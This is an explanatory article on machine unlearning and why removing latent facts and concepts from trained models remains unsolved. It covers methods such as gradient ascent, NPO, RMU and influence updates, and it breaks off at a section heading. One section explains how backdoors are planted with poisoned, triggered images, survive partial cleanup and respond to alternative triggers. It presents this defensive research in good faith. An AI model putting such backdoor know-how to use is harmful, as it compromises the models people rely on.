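# Unlearning implicit and complex concepts in machine learning models: why it remains unsolved

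## What it means to remove something a model has learned

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned some target, such as one person's messages, a copyrighted novel, a bias or a dangerous skill. The surest method is to train a new model without the unwanted material. But training a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes so much computing that companies cannot do it for every request, so researchers look for ways to alter the existing model. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang proposed machine unlearning in 2015, and European data-protection law, with its right to erasure, soon gave researchers a practical reason to study it. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) counted 428 papers on unlearning that year by early December, more than in all earlier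 years combined.

Unlearning works fairly well when someone can identify the target in the training data, but much less well when the target was never written down and only follows from other things the model has learned.

### How training turns text into parameters

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given the beginning of a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve these predictions. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's predictions are close to random. Each correction changes the parameters slightly, and "right" or "around" becomes more probable while words that make no sense there become less probable.

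The correction follows a formula. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and parameters $\theta$, the loss is

$$\ell(x;\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually came next. The loss is small when the model predicted the text well. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla_\theta \ell$, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training takes a small step the other way:

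$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \ell(x;\theta),$$

with $\eta$ setting the size of the step. Each step moves a great many parameters by a tiny amount, and where it moves them depends on where all the earlier steps left them. By the end, no parameter belongs to any one document.

In a database, each record has an address, and a clerk can delete what is stored there. OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI* fairly describes the company's models as "learning machines, not databases". Bogen and colleagues point out that models memorise some of their training data exactly or almost exactly, so OpenAI's further claim that its models keep no copies of their training data is too strong as a general statement about language models. But even a passage that a model can reproduce word for word is not stored in one clearly bounded place that an engineer could find and delete.

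Suppose a program fits a line to a set of points that lie exactly on a straight line. If it refits the line without one of the points, the model's two parameters, slope and intercept, stay the same. They therefore cannot be used to tell whether that point was in the original set. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) uses this example to argue that a model's parameters alone may never prove a deletion, even one carried out perfectly.

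### The retrained model as the standard

Nobody can confirm that a model has lost something by inspecting its parameters, so researchers define success by comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one. The forget set is the data whose effect someone wants to remove, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. The same training procedure, run from scratch on the retain set alone, produces the retrained model. Unlearning succeeds to the extent that the unlearned model resembles the retrained model.

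Training involves chance (the starting values, the order of the examples), so the same data yield a slightly different model each time. The definitions therefore compare distributions of models. In the notation of Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, let $\mathcal{L}(\theta')$ be the distribution of models that come out of the unlearning procedure and $\mathcal{L}(\theta_R)$ the distribution of retrained models. Exact unlearning requires the two to be equal. Approximate unlearning requires only

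$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta'), \mathcal{L}(\theta_R)\big) \le \tau,$$

for some chosen measure of distance and some tolerance $\tau$. The distance may concern the parameters themselves or the model's behaviour on a set of prompts.

Exact unlearning is possible if the developer plans for it before training. A scheme called SISA splits the training data into $N$ separate parts, trains one small model on each, and combines their outputs. To delete data, the developer retrains only the small model whose part contained it, which takes roughly one $N$th of the work of retraining them all. The unlearning is exact because the other models never trained on the deleted data. For large language models, though, Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge such schemes rarely practical because they need a special training pipeline and far more storage, and can't be applied to a model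 that has already been trained in the ordinary way.

Nearly all unlearning work on language models is approximate, and even in easy conditions the approximation is rough. Liu reports on a public competition in 2023 in which entrants had to make a small image model forget particular photographs of faces. The organisers supplied the exact forget set and compared 512 unlearned models with 512 retrained ones. On the organisers' scale, the retrained models scored about 0.19, the winning entry about 0.12, and the simplest method, gradient ascent, about 0.06.

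Unlearning also faces a theoretical obstacle. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) analyzes two-stage ridge regression, a setting simple enough to work out exactly, and compares two models trained on the same data in a different order. Gradient ascent on the same forget set drives the two models apart exponentially fast, so after enough steps they cannot both be close to the one retrained model they are supposed to match. An unlearning procedure that uses only the current parameters and the forget set lacks the training history it needs.

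Under this standard, unlearning a set of documents does not always remove the facts in them. If a fact in the forget set also appears in the retain set, a retrained model may still state it, and Yoon and colleagues hold that a correctly unlearned model should be able to do so too. The standard concerns the influence of certain documents, but a person who wants a fact gone may want it removed whatever its source.

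### Observed information, latent information and higher-order concepts

What else they might be asking for is the subject of a distinction that Bogen and colleagues draw between three targets.

Observed information is data that the training procedure explicitly presents to the model. For example, if a training sentence gives Susan's phone number, the observed information includes that sentence, the number by itself, and the set of all training examples that mention Susan.

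Latent information is information that was absent from the training data but that someone can derive or elicit from what the model learned. Suppose one training text mentions that Carlos will attend a birthday party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another mentions that Susan lives in Philadelphia. The inference that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday is then latent information. It may be false, since Carlos might attend by video call.

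Higher-order concepts are combinations of observed and latent information that show up in the model as coherent knowledge, abstractions or skills. Examples include Spiderman, Marie Curie, justice, toxicity, Cubism and mathematical reasoning. Bogen and colleagues concede that the boundary between these concepts and latent information is arbitrary. They place both on a spectrum that runs from one-step deductions, like the one about Carlos, to broad capabilities.

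The retraining standard is easy to apply only to observed information. A developer can search the training data for Susan's number and remove every text that contains it. The developer must first decide which texts and pictures count as Spiderman before removing him. Removing only the copyrighted images would leave photographs of people dressed as Spiderman for Halloween. Removing everything to do with comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue would probably work, but it would also remove much that nobody wanted to lose.

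### Dana and Lee

Spiderman is at least a name one can search for. The following case, which is invented and serves only as an illustration, lacks even that. A company trains an assistant model on its staff's messages. Two colleagues, Dana and Lee, are a couple and have told nobody at work. No message states it. Six threads bear on it:

1. In the thread for the team calendar, Dana and Lee each ask for the same week in June off.
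2. The travel desk asks why a trade fair that both attended produced only one hotel booking, and Lee replies that Lee "made other arrangements".
3. In a message about a spreadsheet, Lee calls Dana "Pigeon", a nickname that appears nowhere else.
4. Dana, at home with a cold, writes that Lee will bring her laptop to the office in the morning.
5. Dana complains to one group that she has no hot water until Tuesday. Lee asks another group for permission to work from home on Tuesday and let in a plumber.
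6. Dana withdraws from the panel that will decide on Lee's promotion, because of a full diary.

Each of the six threads has an ordinary explanation. For example, many people in the office may want that week in June, and plumbers are often busy. But together, the threads make the relationship much more probable than any one of them does alone.

Bogen and colleagues would call the threads observed information and the relationship latent information. Suppose Dana asks the company to make the model unlearn the relationship. The company must then choose a forget set. A search for documents that state the relationship returns nothing, and if the forget set is empty, the retrained model is just another copy of the original. If the forget set contains all six threads, the retrained model also loses the leave dates, the trade fair and the composition of the promotion panel, which the company has good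 reason to keep, and a seventh thread that nobody noticed may still reveal the relationship. There are 62 other possible selections from the six threads. The definition of exact unlearning applies to every selection but doesn't specify which one to use.

Yoon and colleagues would reply that Dana's request is not machine unlearning. They want to reserve the term for deleting a precisely specified set of data, and they consider a demand to forget a fact a matter of policy, because someone has to decide how far the demand reaches. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, for example, may it still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? No one can answer that from the training data. Yoon and colleagues' definition is reasonable and would prevent a good deal of confusion, but it doesn't solve Dana's problem. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning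 for Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to August 2026, are more accommodating. They accept that facts and capabilities may derive from unknown records, and they ask whoever makes such a request to specify the target and the reference for judging success.

### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues also distinguish removal from suppression, both of which are called unlearning. Removal eliminates the effect of data on the model's parameters, which in practice means retraining the model without that data or using a procedure that provably approximates this. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely. It can use further training or a filter between the model and the user, and it does not guarantee that the information has left the parameters.

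Suppressing an output may leave the information in the model's parameters, where a different prompt can bring it out. Removing the information may not prevent the unwanted output either, because the model generalises. For example, a model that never saw a particular phone number can still produce it after seeing many others. Bogen and colleagues describe a more troubling case, in which a developer retrains a model without any of one patient's records but keeps the records of similar people. When a user supplies the patient's age, address and other public details in the prompt, the model combines them with patterns it learned from the other records and correctly answers a question about the patient's health.

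On this account, removal in this strict sense applies to observed information, while latent information and higher-order concepts are targets for suppression. The stronger guarantee therefore exists only for the easier kind of target. Someone who wants a model to unlearn something like the relationship between Dana and Lee has to rely on suppression, which gives a weaker guarantee.

Bogen and colleagues observe that a filter against pictures of Spiderman must be able to recognise Spiderman, so the system as a whole still contains what its owner wanted to remove. A filter that blocks the statement that Dana and Lee are a couple would likewise have to contain that statement, so the company would be writing down a secret that nobody had written down before.

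### How the common methods work

Most unlearning methods for language models adjust the model's existing parameters. Four of these methods appear often in the literature.

Gradient ascent is the simplest. It takes the training step and reverses the sign, for texts $x$ in the forget set:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \nabla_\theta \ell(x;\theta).$$

This method makes the text less probable, reversing the effect of training. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) introduced it for chosen passages of text in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. They tested it on models of 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, using 200-token passages known to be fairly easy to extract. They counted a passage as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than text it had never seen. By that criterion the method worked, with little or no loss of general ability in the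 larger models, although forgetting many passages at once did more damage than forgetting them in successive batches. The criterion tests only whether the model can reproduce the passage's wording, not whether it has also lost what can be inferred from it.

Later experience with gradient ascent was worse. The loss has no upper limit, so the procedure has no natural stopping point: after the model has given up a text, the steps keep pushing just as hard. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that the model's general usefulness soon dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), replaces the loss with

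$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

which the procedure minimises. Here $(x,y)$ is a prompt and answer from the forget set, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The resulting step is the gradient-ascent step multiplied by a weight,

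$$w = \frac{2\,p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta}}{p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta} + p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta}}.$$

At the start the two probabilities are equal, so the weight is 1. With $\beta = 1$, the weight falls to about 0.18 when the answer has a tenth of its original probability and to about 0.02 when it has a hundredth, so the updates weaken as the answer becomes less likely. In a simplified model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the parameters drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

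NPO was tested on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with twenty questions and answers about each. The model learns about all the authors and must then forget some of them, and a statistical test compares it with a model retrained without them. When the task was to forget a tenth of the authors, NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set was the only method that passed the test while keeping most of the model's general ability. This is a real advance on gradient ascent, but the result concerns observed information, since the forget set spells out the facts about each author that the model is to lose.

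Task-vector subtraction edits a model's parameters directly. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) train a copy of the model further on examples of the unwanted behaviour, then subtract the original parameters from the new ones. This difference, the task vector, is the direction in which the parameters move as the behaviour gets stronger. To weaken the behaviour, they move the original model's parameters the opposite way by an adjustable amount. With a vector from toxic internet comments, the share of toxic outputs from the language model GPT-2 Large fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Gradient ascent reduced the share to zero, but only by destroying the model's ability to predict text.

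Toxicity is one of the higher-order concepts on Bogen and colleagues' list, so this result shows that a method can act on a target that is not a list of documents. This was possible because people had already labelled many comments as toxic and because a reduction was good enough. Complete erasure does more damage to other tasks. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) subtracts tasks from image classifiers, using a description of the task that comes from a different model. At moderate strength, the target task loses 23 percentage points of accuracy and two control tasks lose less than 2 each. Beyond a certain strength, accuracy on the target and the controls falls in parallel, and near complete erasure, the control loses twenty-five points while the target loses its last eight.

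The remaining family of methods scrambles the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes from a text on the way to its output. The best known of these methods is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes RMU as training the model to move its representations of forget data toward a random vector while keeping those of retain data close to what they were. The later layers then receive noise instead of useful information about the forget data. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) reports that RMU is still among the most widely used methods, but also notes that it is blunt, because it collapses all the representations of forget data to a single point. A model retrained without the forget data would instead process that unfamiliar text like any other text.

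Yoon and colleagues therefore classify gradient ascent and NPO as output suppression and RMU as obfuscation, and say that none of the three guarantees a match with the retrained model. Their ranking depends on how they are scored. In one matched comparison on TOFU that Xu and colleagues discuss, a variant of NPO beats RMU on a combined score for memorisation, privacy and general ability, although RMU suppresses memorised answers more strongly. A method based on gradient ascent ranks low in the same comparison because it behaves differently from the reference model, but it ranks high when the privacy score is left out.

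All four methods need examples of the target, and none exist for Dana and Lee. Somebody could write the sentence "Dana and Lee are a couple", use it as the forget set, and apply gradient ascent or NPO until the model no longer produces it, but the six threads would remain in the parameters. Xu and colleagues give a general warning that a convenient forget set can omit records that contributed to the target, and that a model's refusal to answer does not establish that the target has been removed. Under their proposal for deployed systems, the operator would also trace and deal with everything derived from the target, such as summaries and cached answers. Independent facts that merely correlate with the target are covered only if the request includes them, so Dana would have to name the plumber and the nickname herself.

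## Experiments in which a learned pattern is removed

Many unlearning requests concern patterns that are much easier to find than the relationship between Dana and Lee. For example, a spam filter may treat a certain surname as a sign of spam, or an image classifier may recognise handwritten digits by their background colour. Pattern unlearning means removing a pattern that many training examples share, rather than removing single examples. It has worked fairly well, and the experiments show what its success depends on.

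### Correcting the data after training

Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, remove information from a model by estimating what its parameters would have been if training had used corrected data. If a celebrity's leaked address appears in thousands of posts, for example, they keep the posts and correct the address in each. Deleting the posts would throw away everything else in them, and SISA's partial retraining saves no work once every part of the training data contains an affected post. With 20 parts, about 150 scattered posts are enough for that to happen.

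The estimate uses influence functions, a tool from statistics that measures how much a fitted model depends on each data point. Let $\theta^*$ be the trained model, $L(\theta)$ the total loss on the training data, $z_1, \dots, z_m$ the affected points and $\tilde z_1, \dots, \tilde z_m$ their corrected versions. Now add the corrected points to the loss with a weight $\epsilon$ and subtract the originals with the same weight:

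$$\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \Big[ L(\theta) + \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(\ell(\tilde z_i;\theta) - \ell(z_i;\theta)\big) \Big].$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ this is the original model, and at $\epsilon = 1$ it is the model trained on the corrected data. Solving the problem at $\epsilon = 1$ would amount to retraining. Instead, one works out how fast the solution moves at $\epsilon = 0$ and follows that direction for the whole distance. The resulting change in the parameters is

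$$\Delta = H^{-1} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big( g(z_i) - g(\tilde z_i) \big),$$

where $g(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on the point $z$, taken at $\theta^*$, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The Hessian describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained model.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, its estimate of the average of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30. The loss for a number $z$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\theta)^2$, and the estimate with the smallest total loss is the mean, 10. Somebody then discovers that the 30 was a typing error for 10. The gradient of the loss is $\theta - z$, which at $\theta = 10$ equals 0 for the corrected number and $-20$ for the original. Each of the five numbers contributes a curvature of 1, so $H = 5$ and

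$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{5}\,(-20 - 0) = -4.$$

The update moves the estimate from 10 to 6, which is the mean of the corrected list.

The answer is exact because the loss is quadratic, so its curvature is the same everywhere, and because the list still has five numbers. Using the same formula to delete the 30 outright also gives 6, but the mean of the remaining four numbers is 5. The formula is wrong here because it still divides by 5, although the deletion lowers the curvature from 5 to 4.

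The loss of a neural network is not quadratic, and its curvature changes as the parameters move. Warnecke and colleagues can prove that their update stays close to retraining only when the loss is strongly convex, roughly bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, as it is for regularised logistic regression. Even then, their bound on the error grows with the square of the number of changed points. The Hessian of a network with 3.3 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, has about eleven trillion entries, so in practice Warnecke and colleagues approximate its effect without writing it out. A version of the update that requires less computation replaces $H^{-1}$ with a small constant. In the example above, a constant of 0.2 gives the right answer and 0.1 stops at 8, so choosing the constant requires an independent test of whether the update worked.

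Warnecke and colleagues tried both versions on three problems. They first removed sensitive inputs from simple classifiers, including people's names from a spam filter and web addresses from a malware detector for apps. Under a strict formal guarantee, the Hessian-based update kept accuracy close to that of retraining for up to 60 changed inputs, while most rival methods lost accuracy at 20 or fewer. Removing a hundred inputs from the malware detector took 0.63 seconds, compared with 6.82 seconds for retraining.

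Next they trained a small text generator on *Alice in Wonderland*, after inserting many copies of a sentence with an invented telephone number, and the model learned to complete the sentence with that number. They then replaced the digits with phrases from the novel and applied the update. The number became so improbable that an attacker could no longer extract it, and the model instead completed the sentence in the style of the book, as in "My telephone number is the book!". The update that needed less computation was about a thousand times faster than retraining. Training the model further on the corrected text, without the update, left the number extractable.

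In the last problem, an attacker had swapped some of an image classifier's training labels, for example between cats and trucks. With 2,500 swapped labels, the updates restored most of the lost accuracy in 10 to 21 seconds, while retraining took over 15 minutes. With 10,000 swapped labels, neither update could repair the damage.

Warnecke and colleagues knew which names, digits and labels to change because they had selected or planted them. They acknowledge that their method requires someone to detect the unwanted data first, which is a hard problem they leave to others.

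### Pairs that differ only in colour

A bias is a connection between an input and an answer, which makes it harder to list than a telephone number. In *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) remove such connections with counterfactual pairs, two examples that differ only in an attribute that should not affect the answer. They used a coloured version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In one training set, 99% of the images showed each digit in its own colour. A network trained on these images learned to rely on colour and classified only 51.3% of the test images correctly.

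To correct the network, Chen and colleagues took 5,000 images, made a copy of each in a different colour, and applied the influence update as if the copies had replaced the originals. Accuracy rose to 80.0% in 48 seconds. The best rival method, which trained a new network designed to resist the bias, reached 80.4% in 1,658 seconds. They also measured the bias as the average change in the model's prediction when only the colour changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell from 0.49 to 0.20, so about 40% of the bias remained.

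Exact pairs are easy to make for coloured digits, but nobody can photograph the same person as a man and as a woman with everything else unchanged. For celebrity photographs, Chen and colleagues therefore paired pictures of different people who matched on most other labelled attributes. They tested these inexact pairs on a classifier that had learned to associate blonde hair with women, and accuracy on the group it classified least accurately rose from 47.4% to 87.2%.

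The results for language models were less consistent. Each pair consisted of two sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and the measure was how often a model scored the more stereotyped sentence higher, with 50% as the ideal. This rate fell for gender and religion but rose slightly for race, from 57.0% to 57.2% in BERT and from 58.9% to 60.4% in GPT-2. This may be because two sentences about race usually differ in other ways too, so the update cannot isolate race. Chen and colleagues list the need for pairs with labelled attributes as a limitation, since many datasets lack these labels.

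### The Unlearning Information Bottleneck

In *Unlearning Information Bottleneck*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2024) give a general description of a pattern and build an unlearning method around it. They observe that most unlearning methods treat the data to be removed as a random sample, but real requests often concern something systematic.

Let each of $N$ training examples have features $x^{(n)}$ and labels $y^{(n)}$. Choose a set $K$ of feature positions and a set $L$ of label positions. The pattern point is then everything found at those positions, across all the examples:

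$$z_{KL} = \big\{\big(x[k]^{(n)},\, y[l]^{(n)}\big) \;:\; k \in K,\; l \in L\big\}_{n=1}^{N}.$$

If the training data were a table with one row per example, a pattern point would specify columns to remove, rather than rows as in an ordinary deletion request. For coloured digits, $K$ would contain the inputs that carry the colour, and $L$ would contain the digit labels that have become associated with it.

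The method aims at parameters that contain what the model needs to give the right answers and as little else as possible. Han and colleagues express this with mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$ and is zero when the two are unrelated. If $X$ and $Y$ are the features and labels of the data that remain after the removal, the objective is

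$$\min_\theta \; \big[-I(Y;\theta) + \beta\, I(X;\theta)\big].$$

The first term favours parameters that carry information about the labels. The second penalises information about the inputs, with $\beta$, set between 0.01 and 0.1, controlling the strength of the penalty. This restriction is why the method is called a "bottleneck". Information about colour should be among the first to be removed once colour no longer helps to predict the digit.

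Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a neural network, so Han and colleagues derive an upper bound on the information about inputs and a lower bound on the information about labels. Their algorithm works through the network layer by layer. For each pattern point in the request, it estimates the point's influence on the parameters and shifts them to cancel that influence. It then applies regularisation, a further correction that depends on the point, before estimating the point's contribution to the bound and adjusting the parameters again.

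The objective penalises information about all inputs equally and has no term specific to colour. Only the influence update and the correction tied to the pattern point act specifically on colour, and both require the positions in $K$ and $L$. The method is therefore closer to that of Warnecke and colleagues than its information-theoretic language suggests.

Han and colleagues tested it on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The request covered a tenth of the features related to systematic patterns. The F1 score in the table measures classification quality and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

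| Method | MNIST: F1 | MNIST: minutes | MNIST: membership score | CIFAR-10: F1 | CIFAR-10: minutes | CIFAR-10: membership score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 97.85% | 18.42 | 21.25% | 93.65% | 56.76 | 28.96% |
| Influence update alone | 92.59% | 1.04 | 6.27% | 85.88% | 3.16 | 10.32% |
| Influence update with bottleneck | 94.37% | 1.27 | 4.33% | 86.79% | 3.49 | 7.08% |

The method is about fifteen times as fast as retraining, but its F1 score is 3.5 points lower on MNIST and 6.9 points lower on CIFAR-10. The bottleneck adds 1.8 points on MNIST and 0.9 on CIFAR-10 over the plain influence update. Forgetting a random tenth of the images led to smaller losses against retraining, 2.9 points on MNIST and 3.8 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, removing a systematic pattern therefore lowered the score nearly twice as much as removing random images.

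F1 measures only how well the model still works, so a separate experiment tested whether the pattern was gone. Each digit in the training images had its own background colour, and the colours were the pattern to be unlearned. The test images paired digits and colours at random, so any remaining correlation between the colour and the predicted digit had to come from the bias learned in training. The correlation fell during unlearning with the bottleneck but not with the baseline method. This is the most relevant evidence Han and colleagues offer, but they publish it as a curve without a final value.

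The membership scores are hard to interpret because Han and colleagues treat higher as better in their appendix but lower as better in their main text. A membership-inference attack uses a model's confidence to guess whether a particular example was in its training data. The appendix defines the score as 100% minus the share of forgotten examples that the attack still classifies as training data. Under that definition, the 4.33% on MNIST, which the main text presents as an improvement, would mean that the attack still identifies about 96% of the forgotten examples. If the main text is right, 4.33% is presumably the share that the attack identifies.

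Under either reading of the score, 4.33% is far from the retrained model's 21.25%. Ordinary further training on the retained data came closer, at 15.76%. The attack also concerns whole images, so its score would be weak evidence of whether the colour pattern was gone, even if the direction of the score were clear.

### Backdoors that only part of the evidence reveals

A backdoor is a pattern that an attacker plants in a model. The attacker adds a small mark, the trigger, to some training images and gives them all the same false label. The trained model classifies ordinary images correctly but assigns the attacker's label to any image that carries the trigger. A defender who knows the trigger can add it to other images, label them correctly, and train the model further on them.

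However, defenders may find only some of the poisoned images. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) shows that retraining without the discovered images then fails. The undiscovered images all carry the same mark, so a few of them are enough for the model to learn the backdoor again. When the corruption consists of random labelling errors, the undiscovered ones leave the model wrong about those particular images, but the damage hardly spreads because the images have nothing in common. A model therefore needs fewer examples to relearn a more regular corruption.

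REM uses this regularity against the backdoor, in four steps:

1. It adds new, untrained neurons to the network.
2. It applies negative preference optimization to the known poisoned images, using only the original part of the network, until that part no longer gives the attacker's answer.
3. It trains the enlarged network on all the data, to repair the damage from the previous step. All the known poisoned images pass through one fixed set of the new neurons, which becomes a channel for the backdoor, while every other image passes through a random set.
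4. It throws the new neurons away.

During the repair, the network relearns the backdoor from undiscovered poisoned images, but much of what it learns from them ends up in the neurons that REM discards. In one test with half of the poisoned images known, the backdoor worked on around 10% of poisoned images after REM, down from 99.0%. That is chance level with ten categories. Schoepf and colleagues also averaged results over three kinds of corruption and ten discovery rates, from 10% to 100%. Models repaired with REM labeled 81% of the corrupted images correctly, compared with 54% for retrained models. Both methods gave about 90.5% accuracy on clean images.

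Other methods worked only for the kind of corruption they were built for. Potion, for example, weakens the small group of parameters most responsible for the known corrupted examples. It does well on triggers, which probably depend on a few neurons. It fails badly on random labelling errors, whose effects are not concentrated in one part of the model, and trying to remove them ruins the model's general accuracy.

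A backdoor can also respond to marks that the attacker never used as triggers. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a search for these alternative triggers. After the model was trained on correctly labelled images containing them, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 stayed above 95% for three well-known kinds of backdoor. For a fourth kind it fell almost to chance, though not on CIFAR-100. The proposed explanation is that many different marks lead into the same region of the model's internal space, so training one of them away leaves the others working. A defender who tested only the known trigger could easily miss the others.

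### Removing a whole class

Class unlearning aims to make an image classifier unable to recognise a class, or category, such as "deer". The target is easy to find because every training image has a class label. But classes share features, so removing all the features the model uses to recognise deer may also make it worse at recognising horses.

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Class Machine Unlearning for Complex Data via Concepts Inference and Data Poisoning*, used concepts with ordinary names to decide which part of the images to corrupt. They trained a second model to describe each image through these concepts and rank them by their contribution to the classification. For deer in CIFAR-10, the most important concept was "antlers" and the next was "propellers", which suggests that the classifier had partly confused the two. Chang and colleagues pasted pictures of planes over the main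 features of the deer images, changed the labels, and continued training on these images together with normal images of the other classes.

In the best version, accuracy on the deer training images fell to 1.6%, while overall accuracy was 96.8%, about the same as the 96.4% of a retrained model. The procedure took 122 seconds, while retraining took 580. When the deer were completely covered and the images were given one chosen false label, the model still recognised 99.3% of the original deer images. The altered images no longer showed any part of a deer, so training on them did not affect what the model had learned about deer. Random labels without covering reduced the accuracy to 17.6%.

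Using concepts helped less on CIFAR-100, where the target was the class "boy". The concept method reduced accuracy on the class to 3.4% in 578 seconds, while random labels alone reduced it to 4.8% in 297 seconds. For a class with few images, finding out which concepts matter may not be worth the extra time.

Chang and colleagues also applied the idea to Vicuna, a language model that gives its name when users ask about it. They located the tokens that contributed most to such answers, replaced the name with asterisks, and trained the model on the altered answers. The name appeared 910 times across the answers to 911 questions before the training and never afterwards. The model's score on a broad test of knowledge hardly changed, from 49.7 to 49.8. This is an effective way to stop a model from using a name, but it is suppression in the sense of Bogen and colleagues, because the test counted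 occurrences of the name and did not examine what the model could still infer about its identity.

Later work tries to separate the features that belong to one class from those it shares with others. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MeGU*, give the example of a dinosaur and a wolf, which share some visual features but not others. Unlearning the dinosaur should affect only the features that the wolf does not need. Their method uses a second model, which handles both images and text, to rate how strongly sample images from each class resemble the other classes. Based on these ratings, it gives each image in the forget set a false but plausible label. If the new label is too similar to the old one, the model may not forget enough, and if it is too different, the training may damage the model. The method also adds two noise patterns to each image. One contains features that the classifier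 associates with the new label, and the other disrupts those it associates with the old one.

On CIFAR-100, MeGU reduced a standard classifier's accuracy on rockets from 82.8% to zero. Accuracy on everything else was 75.8%, close to the 76.2% of a retrained model. With a different type of classifier, MeGU took at least 59% less time than retraining. Shared features matter most when the target is only part of a class, such as rockets within a broader class of vehicles. In that setting, MeGU kept accuracy on the remaining data 2.5 and 3.7 points higher than two older methods did.

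MeGU's results look worse when the images to be forgotten share no pattern. Wang and colleagues used it to try to remove the influence of 100 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. A model retrained without those images still classified 94.4% of them correctly, because it had learned the same categories from other pictures. After MeGU the figure was 85.6%, so the method had removed more than the influence of those images. Wang and colleagues count MeGU's lower score in a membership-inference attack, 34.0% against 74.4% for the retrained model, as a gain in privacy, but it is also a departure from the standard set by the retrained model, as with the bottleneck method.

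### What these removals depend on

In each successful case, someone could state where in the data the pattern lay, produce corrected data without it, and measure whether the model still used it. All three are difficult to do with the relationship between Dana and Lee.

A digit's colour lies in known inputs of every image, a surname has its own column in a spam filter's table, and every picture of a deer has the label "deer". It is harder to say what would go into $K$ and $L$ for Dana and Lee, because only their names connect the six threads. "Pigeon" occurs in one thread, the hotel booking in another and the plumber in a third. The company could index the names, but that would remove nearly everything the model knows about two of its employees. It could also list the telling words in each thread by hand, but only if somebody had already recognised them as clues, and the list would not help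 with threads that nobody had noticed. REM can deal with undiscovered poisoned images because they carry the same mark as the discovered ones, whereas a seventh thread, perhaps about a parking permit, need not resemble the other six.

A different problem with corrected data is that the correction may change nothing. A red 3 can be recoloured green and remain an equally good example of a 3. For Dana and Lee, the corrected data would be each message as they would have written it if they were not a couple. Several of the threads also have an ordinary explanation, so their messages would stay the same. If the corrected version $\tilde z$ is identical to the original $z$, the two gradients in the influence formula cancel and the update is zero, although the thread is still evidence of the relationship.

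The company could also change accurate messages. Replacing "Pigeon" with "Dana" would do no harm. Inventing a second hotel booking or moving Lee's leave to July would weaken the inference, but the model would then give wrong answers about bookings and leave, which the company wanted to keep correct. Other techniques do not avoid the problem. Even linear concept erasure, which removes a property from a model's internal representations, needs examples labelled as having or lacking that property.

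Removal is easy to measure when there is a definite test for the target. Testing a model on digits in random colours shows whether it has a colour bias, and testing it on pictures of deer shows whether it still recognises deer. The company could ask the model whether Dana and Lee are a couple and count the answers, as Chang and colleagues did with the name Vicuna. But a model that never confirms the relationship might still suggest Lee when somebody asks whom to call if Dana falls ill. None of the experiments above had to test for this, because none of their targets could be deduced from other facts the model was meant to keep.

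The company's target is also unclear. A colour bias should be reduced to zero correlation, but the model should give Dana and Lee the same chance of a relationship that a model without the evidence would give any two colleagues. If it denied their relationship more firmly than others, the denial would draw attention to the relationship. A retrained model could show the right level, but the company would first have to settle on a forget set.

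## Experiments showing that models infer what no document states

The removals above all had a specific, identifiable target. Dana's request makes sense only if a model trained on the six threads would infer the relationship. The model might instead learn each thread without connecting them, in which case the company would have nothing to unlearn.

A model could combine the threads during training, so that its parameters already contain the relationship when somebody asks about it. Or a user could paste the threads into a question, and the model could infer the relationship from them. Unlearning changes the model's parameters, so it cannot remove text that a user supplies later.

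### Inference during training

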